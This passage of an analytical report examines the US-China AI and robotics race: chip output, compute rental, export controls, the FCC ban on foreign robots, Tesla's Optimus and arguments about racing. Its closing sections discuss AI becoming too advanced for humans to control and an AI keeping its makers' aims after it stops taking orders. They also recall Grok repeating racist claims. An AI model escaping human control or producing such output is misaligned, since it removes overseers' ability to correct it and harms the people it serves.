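Much of the work of running a chatbot is moving data rather than doing calculations, and Epoch AI thinks the better version of Huawei's 950 may move as much data per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Huawei is also good at connecting large numbers of chips. It plans to ship a system this year that links up to 8,192, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Distant chips in such a system have to share connections, so its performance depends heavily on software, and Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge it.

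China has other chip designers besides Huawei. Iluvatar CoreX says its Tiangai 300 beats Nvidia's H200 on some measures, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). But these are the company's own results on selected tests, and the H200 is a generation older than the chips in Colossus 2. A good design also doesn't help much without enough memory and factory capacity to make it in volume, and the other Chinese designers compete with Huawei for both.

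Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put its plans to sell AI chips worldwide on hold because Chinese customers want more than it can make. If Huawei had too little electricity at home, it would have had a good reason to export.

### DeepSeek, Moonshot and foreign chips

DeepSeek has had more success running models on Huawei's chips than training them. It couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In December 2026, TechNode reported DeepSeek's statement that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks, whereas each customer request needs relatively few chips and a failure affects only the requests on those chips.

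According to Gerke's German article *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, DeepSeek also plans a cluster of about a gigawatt using the Ascend 950DT, the version with more memory. If the cluster used as much power per chip as Epoch AI expects of Horinger's next building, it would need about 560,000 chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of them this year. The finished cluster would draw slightly more power than Colossus 2 but have about a quarter of its computing capacity.

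Other Chinese developers may have got further with training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the claim is true, Chinese hardware can train large models, though not necessarily as fast or as cheaply as Nvidia's.

#### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. Nobody knows how much they rent, but *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. Even the low figure is eight times the capacity of Horinger and about three-quarters of what Huawei will produce in 2026.

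On 19 November, the United States issued a rule requiring a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule's effect will depend on how many licences officials grant and whether data centres can tell who their customers really are, since a Chinese company could rent computing power through a firm registered elsewhere.

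The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when Moonshot released the weights. If every new model started that far behind, releasing one every six months would let the gap grow to about eight months before each release, and releasing one a year would let it grow to about fourteen.

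This is a worst case, because Moonshot could release smaller updates in between or find more chips in China. The sources may also speak for the company, which has an interest in making the controls look harmful.

Washington could also help China by allowing more chip exports. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that wants to keep export controls, calculates that three million H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so such a sale would equal more than three years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate.

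### Musk's changing forecasts

In a podcast published on 6 January 2026, Musk predicted that "China will far exceed the rest of the world in AI compute". According to Climateer Invest's *Elon Musk says China will 'far exceed the rest of the world'* (2026), a repost of a Business Insider article, he argued that electricity was the limiting factor for AI and that China would have the most of it. He also said China would "figure out the chips", partly because improvements at the cutting edge were bringing smaller and smaller gains.

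Two weeks later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said the world would soon be "producing more chips than we can turn on — except for China". Asia Times (2026) quotes the full sentence, but Fortune leaves out "except for China". In February he told Patel that electricity output was almost flat everywhere outside China.

By July Musk was giving chips more weight. In The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, he said that China lacked the most advanced chips but would eventually build its own lithography machines. According to the Italian newspaper Il Foglio (2026), he thinks Beijing is close to solving the problem. Epoch AI's forecast of after 2030 is safer, because it is based on a detailed account of what SMIC can make, while Musk gave little evidence for his.

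In September Musk told Ted Cruz, a Republican senator and podcast host, that "whoever controls the factories that make the AI chips will win the race". The News International's *Elon Musk says one factor could decide who wins AI race* (2026) reports that he treated the number of such factories as the only thing that mattered.

The January and September statements can both be true only if China gets the electricity and the factories. In January, Musk assumed chips would be plentiful and the country able to power them would win, but in September he assumed chips would be scarce. He may have changed his mind or been describing different periods, but the reports don't include an explanation.

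Both arguments suited his companies. SpaceX wants to put data centres in orbit, where solar panels get constant sunlight, and the main reason to do so is a shortage of power on the ground. Musk told Patel that space would be the cheapest place for AI within 36 months. Patel calculated that launching 100 gigawatts of computing a year would take about 10,000 flights of SpaceX's Starship rocket, more than one an hour. The September argument supports building a chip factory in the United States, as Tesla and SpaceX want to do.

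So far, the September statement describes the situation better than Musk's January forecast. China had far more electricity than the United States throughout 2026, yet Huawei made less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The January forecast has no date and could still come true, but trends in chip production don't suggest it will before 2030.

### Taiwan

Musk told Cruz that almost all the factories for advanced AI chips are in Taiwan, and that a Chinese invasion would cut the world off from them. Nvidia designs its chips but relies on TSMC to make them, mostly in Taiwan. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force.

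"Cut off" is a little too strong, because TSMC has also begun making Nvidia chips in Arizona. If factories outside Taiwan could supply even a tenth of Nvidia's present output, that would still be more than twice what Huawei makes. Existing data centres would also keep running. But American companies would lose most of their new chips, and China's roughly 25-fold disadvantage would shrink sharply almost immediately.

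China wouldn't necessarily gain working factories. Musk pointed out to Patel that all chip plants use machines from about five companies, including ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan and KLA of the United States. These companies would presumably stop sending parts and engineers, and such complicated machines can't run for long without them.

Huawei has depended on Taiwan too. A teardown of the 910C, the main chip at Horinger, found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects the 950 to rely much more on China's SMIC, so China is becoming less exposed to a war over Taiwan, but it is also losing access to the better Taiwanese parts.

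### Terafab

Terafab is the chip plant that Tesla and SpaceX plan to build, starting at Tesla's Austin site. Musk says existing chipmakers can't produce enough chips for his robots, cars and data centres. At the December shareholder meeting, Tesla said it would begin commissioning machinery in the first half of 2027 and still aimed for volume production in late 2028. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Tesla gave no full construction schedule or cost.

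Musk told Patel that he would buy ordinary chipmaking machines, use them in an unconventional way, and later modify them to work faster. Terafab should be able to buy the ASML machines that SMIC can't. But SMIC has made chips for more than twenty years, and neither Tesla nor SpaceX has run an advanced chip factory. Even with the best machines, reaching a good yield usually takes years, because engineers have to find the causes of defects across hundreds of production steps.

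Terafab will also come too late for some of the products it is meant to supply. Tesla expects volume production of its AI5 chip, for cars and robots, around the second quarter of 2027, more than a year before the plant reaches volume. Outside suppliers will have to make the early chips. Given how often Tesla misses production dates, Terafab is unlikely to reduce America's dependence on Taiwan much before 2029. Its data centre chips would still need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from South Korea.

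### Whether power or chips limit each country

Chips clearly limit China now. If Huawei could match Nvidia's output in H100 equivalents, those chips would need about 48 gigawatts at Horinger's efficiency, less than a tenth of the capacity China added in 2025. Solar and wind don't run all the time, so the real share would be higher, but China could probably supply the power. A large sale of H200s or a breakthrough in memory would therefore lead to working data centres quite quickly.

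The American case is less clear. At Colossus 2's efficiency, Nvidia's 2026 output would need about 20 gigawatts, which is a lot for a country that added about 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, much of it solar. Fortune reported in January that two large data centres in Santa Clara, California, might sit empty for years while they waited for power. However, there is little sign yet of the mass of idle chips Musk predicted, partly because companies with enough money can install their own turbines.

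Electricity is probably a tighter limit than chips in the United States, but not by much. *SpaceX* (Heffernan, 2026), an enthusiastic article for investors, describes a path from 1.4 gigawatts of computing in October 2026 to 10 by the end of 2027. By Musk's rule, the extra 8.6 gigawatts would power about 2.8 million GB300s, nearly half the chips Nvidia will make this year. If SpaceX found that much electricity, it would still have to outbid almost everyone else for the chips.

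More turbines and faster grid connections would soon make chips the main limit in the United States too. Cheaper solar equipment would also help increase the power supply, but much of it would have to come from China. Fortune reports that Tesla was in talks to buy $2.9 billion of this equipment from Chinese suppliers to make its own solar panels.

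## Government policy and the argument for moving faster

China's government pays for robots, places to train them, and research. The American government has instead mostly restricted foreign robots. These restrictions affect Tesla both because it competes with Chinese robot makers and because it buys Chinese parts.

### China's support for robot makers

China's leaders named embodied AI as a priority in their 2025 work report and called it a top "new industry track" in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. A related programme is meant to build trial production lines for humanoids and double the number of robots per factory worker by 2030. Most of those robots will have to be industrial ones, because China still makes far fewer humanoids.

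The money comes from several levels of government. According to MERICS, a national venture capital fund and three regional ones have 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) to invest over 20 years. That averages 50 billion yuan a year, which robot makers share with companies in other emerging technologies. Some provinces and cities pay up to 30% of the cost of innovative automation projects, or give discounts to buyers of humanoids. Large training centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei coordinate movement data for startups, so a small company doesn't have to buy and staff hundreds of robots itself.

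China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, counted about 150 humanoid makers and is uneasy about how many there are. The industry ministry counted over 140 makers and more than 330 models in 2025. Chan reports that the government publicly warned of a possible bubble that year because commercial use was lagging behind. The state subsidises the industry while warning about it, probably because every large city wants its own robot company and Beijing would prefer fewer and stronger ones.

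### How subsidies can raise shipments

A subsidy changes who buys a robot without changing what the robot can do. A buyer who cares only about money will order one if:

value of the robot to the buyer ≥ price × (1 − subsidy rate)

UBTech's Walker S3 reportedly starts at 180,000 yuan. Under the two-year rule from Guotai's calculation, a robot that is 80% as productive as a worker is worth 128,000 yuan on one shift, so a factory wouldn't buy it. If the city paid 30% of the price, the factory would pay 126,000 yuan, slightly less than the robot is worth to it. Research firms would record a shipment, even though the robot was worth 52,000 yuan less than its full price. UBTech doesn't expect to reach 80% until 2027, so the shortfall today is probably larger.

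Training centres weaken the link further. A centre that buys 100 humanoids adds 100 to the year's shipments even if none of them does a paid job, and it may not need more once it has enough data. State-owned companies placed many of the 2025 orders, and their reasons for buying are harder to judge. A power company may order a robot to save money or because officials want it to, and the order doesn't show which.

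Repeat orders from private companies paying full price would be much better evidence, especially after a subsidy had ended. There is similar evidence for China's electric cars, whose sales kept growing after the central government ended its national purchase subsidy at the end of 2022.

American politicians go further and say that subsidies explain why Chinese robots are cheap. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said that Unitree and others were "cheating against American robot makers", according to Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026). In Global Times' *US commerce secretary reportedly signals possible action on Chinese robots after review* (2026), Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, replied to similar remarks from Washington that the robots sell because they are competitive.

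Unitree is a poor example of what Moolenaar alleges. Its net profit margin was about 21% in the first nine months of 2026, so it can't be selling most of its robots below cost. However, its accounts don't show how many of its customers were spending public money, and loss-making companies such as UBTech may fit the accusation better.

### China's proposed controls on AI exports

China also wants more control over AI exports. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that is already public. Until a final list takes effect, exporters have to register the listed technologies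 in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft covers AI technology, so a finished robot would probably not need a licence just for being a robot. It is less clear whether its software would need one. A vision-language-action model is an AI model, and installing a restricted one in robots abroad might count as deploying it overseas.

The proposal would have little effect on the current competition between models, because anyone can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro and Moonshot could keep selling access to it online. Future open releases would still need a licence, though through a simplified process. This would give Beijing some power to hold back a later, better model, much as it can already do with rare earths.

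### The American ban on new foreign robots

The American measure with the most immediate effect came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment. On 28 July 2026 it added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States, and products on the list can't get it. The FCC acted on the findings of a group of security agencies convened by the White House (FCC, 2026).

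The agencies argued that networked robots could collect data for foreign intelligence services or be taken over remotely. The passages the FCC quotes describe possible misuse, not past incidents. The ban applies only to new models. According to an FCC fact sheet, shops can keep selling already authorised models, owners can keep using their robots, and the ban does not affect federal government purchases.

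The definition covers robots heavier than about 2 kilograms that move along the ground and have sensors, a network connection and control software. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* that humanoids, robot dogs and many warehouse vehicles qualify, but fixed industrial arms don't. The maker's nationality is irrelevant, so a robot that a German or American company builds abroad is treated the same as a Chinese one.

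The desire to bring production home can explain a rule that broad, but fear of Chinese espionage can't. Some supporters of the ban are open about wanting to bring production home. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?* argues that keeping new Unitree models out would create the demand needed for an "American Unitree", and that acting early keeps costs down because it gives American companies certainty and lets them start building domestic supply chains.

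American robot makers had spent months lobbying for action against cheap Chinese humanoids, according to Semafor's *FCC ban on new Chinese robots also hits US firms*. Evan Beard, whose company Standard Bots makes robot arms from mostly American parts, wants similar rules for fixed arms, which would cover his competitors.

Researchers have more to lose. KrASIA's *US robot curbs lay bare industry's dependence on Chinese parts* cites a trade association's review of 31 papers led by American universities that used humanoid or four-legged robots, 28 of which used Unitree's. Researchers can still buy the models on sale today, but Morrison Foerster warns that even small changes to a model may need a new authorisation. The Unitree robots sold in America could therefore fall behind those sold elsewhere.

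In October the FCC gave the American chipmaker Intel a one-year waiver for foreign-made robotic devices to avoid disrupting its chip production, according to Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026). The law firm Wiley, evidently referring to the same decision, describes it in *Covered List Roundup* (2026) as the first to allow hardware changes to a robot that already had authorisation.

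### What the ban means for Optimus

Tesla benefits from the ban because new Chinese robots of Optimus's size now need an exemption to enter the American market. Xpeng plans to launch Iron in 2027, and UBTech's Walker S3 came out four months after the ban. But Tesla has no Optimus to sell yet, so the ban doesn't yet protect any Optimus sales.

The same rule could be a problem for Tesla once it starts selling Optimus. To count as domestic, a robot must be made in the United States, and American components must account for more than 65% of its component cost, rising to 75% in 2029. KrASIA, citing FCC guidance, gives 2028 as the date for the 65% requirement. Tesla expects its first outside deliveries around the end of 2027, so the requirement would apply to most sales even if it starts in 2028.

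Optimus meets the first condition because Tesla assembles it in California. The second is much harder to meet. The research firm Gavekal estimates that actuators make up 40% to 60% of a humanoid's hardware cost. If all of Optimus's actuators came from abroad, American parts could make up at most 60% of its hardware cost.

The Morgan Stanley ratio used earlier, in which parts from outside China cost about 2.8 times as much, gives a rough idea of the price of complying. If x is the share of today's Chinese parts, by value, that Tesla replaces with American ones, then:

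American share of cost = 2.83x ÷ (1 + 1.83x)

Tesla would reach 65% by replacing about 40% of the parts, because the American replacements are expensive and so count for more. A robot that now costs $60,000 would then cost about $103,000, or about $117,000 at the 75% threshold. These estimates are probably too high, like the earlier ones based on this ratio. A Chinese supplier could also make the actuators in an American factory, which might count as domestic production.

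There are two possible ways around the requirement. The component rule doesn't apply to commercial off-the-shelf products, but federal purchasing rules define these as goods a company already sells in substantial quantities, so a robot with no customers would have trouble qualifying. Tesla could also ask the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, for a conditional approval. Applicants have until 1 January 2028 and must commit to manufacturing in the United States. Morrison Foerster thinks an application is very unlikely to succeed if the supply chain depends heavily on China.

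All of this is an inference from the general rules, because the FCC hasn't published a ruling on Optimus. But the companies with the clearest advantage are those that already buy most of their parts in the United States, which Tesla may not do.

### Tariffs and trade talks

The Commerce Department opened an investigation into imported robots and industrial machinery in September 2025. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told executives in a closed meeting that he didn't want "state-subsidized robotics attacking us in America", according to notes obtained by Politico and quoted in Global Times.

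President Donald Trump announced the outcome on 28 October in the White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026). The department had found that the imports threaten national security, but Trump imposed no new tariffs. He ordered talks with trading partners instead, as Stan (2026) reports in *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*. If the talks fail, he can still impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or create a programme to encourage investment in American production.

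Sun (2026) reports in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* that the window for talks runs until 26 April 2027 and that there were still no new tariffs in mid-November. Chinese robots already faced some American tariffs before the investigation ended. Phoenix points out that the delay pushed any increase past the November midterm elections, in which the cost of living was voters' main concern.

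New tariffs would probably hurt Tesla more than they helped it. The investigation covers finished robots as well as the parts and machine tools Tesla needs. If half of Optimus's $60,000 cost were imported parts, a 25% tariff (an illustrative rate) would add $7,500 per robot. Sun found that the United States imports about half of its machine tools and has no company confirmed to make grinders for small gears in volume. Tesla builds most of its own production equipment, but it or its suppliers will need machines like these to make millions of robot gears.

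### Bills in Congress

Congress is considering several bills, two of which share the abbreviation GUARD Act. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), one is part of the annual defence bill that the House passed on 22 July. That bill still needs the Senate's agreement and the president's signature to become law. The other is a separate bill, H.R. 9129.

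| Measure | What it does | Who promoted it | Likely effect on Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC ban, in force since July 2026 | Keeps new models of foreign-made mobile robots off the market | American robot makers, security agencies | Fewer rivals, but pressure to replace Chinese parts |
| Trade investigation, in talks | Could lead to tariffs or quotas on robots, machinery and parts | Commerce Department | Higher costs if tariffs cover parts |
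| H.R. 9129, introduced in June 2026 | Requires security reviews of humanoids and robot dogs from China and other adversaries, and restricts any not reviewed within a year | Moolenaar, Jay Obernolte, Jennifer McClellan | Little beyond the FCC ban |
| GUARD Act in the defence bill | Stops the Pentagon buying humanoids from adversaries | House of Representatives | A small potential market with fewer rivals |
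| American Security Robotics Act, introduced in March 2026 | Limits federal use of Chinese ground robots | Tom Cotton, Chuck Schumer, Elise Stefanik | The same, across the federal government |

IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears* (2026) describes the one-year rule in H.R. 9129. The FCC has since done most of what that bill would do, though a law would be harder for a later administration to reverse. The two bills about government purchases address federal buyers, which the FCC's ban doesn't cover. IEEE Spectrum's *Proposed Chinese Robot Ban Is Latest U.S. Tech Sovereignty Move* (2026) describes the Cotton bill as part of a wider effort to remove Chinese technology from sensitive uses, such as port cranes and security cameras.

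At a House hearing in July, Michael Robbins of the uncrewed vehicle industry's association urged Congress to act before Chinese robots spread. He argued that China was repeating its successful drone strategy, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026).

None of these measures gives American companies a way to replace what they can no longer buy. Peter Cowhey, a former FCC official, told Nikkei Asia that the ban was "an incoherent policy of forcing import substitution" because it had no mechanism for moving from Chinese products to American ones. The national robotics strategy that Boston Dynamics has been calling for could provide that mechanism. China's combination of funds, training centres and purchase subsidies is wasteful, but it at least helps companies build the supply chain the government wants.

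The ban may not give investors much certainty. CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* noted that it came shortly before a planned visit by Xi Jinping, and Semafor thought it could become a bargaining chip. A company that built an American actuator factory because of the ban would lose money if Washington later lifted the ban in a deal with China.

### Musk's case for building first

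In August 2026, the same month as his post about China, Musk told Cursor's staff that AI would inevitably become too advanced for humans to control, and that SpaceX's AI division therefore had to build it before other companies did. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) relays this account from The Information. The account is a paraphrase, so Musk may have explained himself more fully, but as reported he was talking about rival companies, not China.

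Landymore objects that if nobody can control the technology, it makes no difference who builds it first. On a more charitable reading, it matters a great deal who builds it, because an AI that no longer takes orders might still keep the aims its makers gave it, as adults keep some of the values they grew up with.

The disagreement is easier to see as a formula:

benefit of being first = chance that the builder can shape the AI × (value if you win − value if the rival wins)

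Musk's argument works only if the builder can have lasting influence over an AI that it can't control. If there is no chance of that, building the AI before a rival brings no benefit, however bad the rival. xAI's difficulty in shaping its chatbot, Grok, gives reason to doubt that it would have such influence. Landymore recalls that Grok has repeated racist claims and called itself an incarnation of Hitler.

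Musk's conduct also fits the argument poorly. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he founded xAI the same year. By the summer of 2026 SpaceX was renting computers to Anthropic, which Musk had just described as the leader. He would be unlikely to allow this if he thought it vital to beat Anthropic.

### Whether a close rival justifies speed

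Applied to countries, the argument assumes that China is close behind, that slowing down would give it the lead, and that an American victory would be safer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the best published case for something like it in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He thinks that if companies in democracies stopped building powerful AI, authoritarian governments would carry on, and that the technology could help those governments make their rule permanent. He wants to deny China advanced chips for a few years so that democracies can build a lead and use some of it to develop AI more carefully. He doesn't conclude that everyone should go as fast as possible. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competition, though that doesn't make his reasoning wrong.

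The first premise is about right for AI models, where the gap is a few months, but not for computing power, where China is far behind. It is also unclear whether China has the same goal as the United States. MERICS finds that the Communist Party sees AI mainly as an economic input to be spread through factories and services, and human-level AI only as a possible further aim. China's lead in humanoid robot shipments is evidence that it is succeeding at spreading AI through the economy, but not much evidence of progress toward human-level AI.

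Whether slowing down gives away the lead depends on how much and for how long:

lead left = lead at the start − months of slowdown × (1 − new speed ÷ old speed)

With a three-month lead, American companies could work at half speed for six months before China drew level, and with a nine-month lead they could do so for eighteen months. This is why Amodei puts so much weight on chips. The calculation assumes that China keeps its own pace, which is too pessimistic if Chinese developers learn partly from American models, because slower American progress would then slow them too. It also applies only to companies that are ahead. SpaceXAI is trailing, so speeding up would mainly leave the leaders with less time to spare.

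The safety premise is the weakest, because racing leaves less time for safety work. In an invented example, racing gives a country an 80% chance of winning and a 50% chance of building an AI it can shape, while a slower approach gives 60% and 75%. The chance of both winning and shaping the AI is then 40% with racing and 45% without. If all other outcomes are equally bad, racing is better only if it raises the chance of winning by a larger proportion than it lowers the chance of shaping the AI. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be worse than losing control of the AI would accept a larger loss of safety for the same gain in the chance of winning.

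Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman go further in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), arguing that if advanced AI is powerful enough to be worth racing for, it is also powerful enough to make the race extremely dangerous. The winner may lose control of the AI, and the loser may go to war to stop the winner. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang similarly expect governments to sabotage a rival's AI projects rather than accept its dominance, so a country that raced ahead might never benefit from its lead.

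Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does too, and races only because it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so promises to stop are worthless. If Musk is right that nobody will be able to control the most advanced AI, the trust dilemma is the better description, because winning would bring little benefit.

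A trust dilemma can be solved if each side can check on the other. AI is easier to check than most software because training the largest models takes huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. But from satellite images, Epoch AI could estimate only a wide range for Horinger's capacity, and the images couldn't show whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. To check more closely, both governments would have to let inspectors or monitoring devices into their most valuable data centres.
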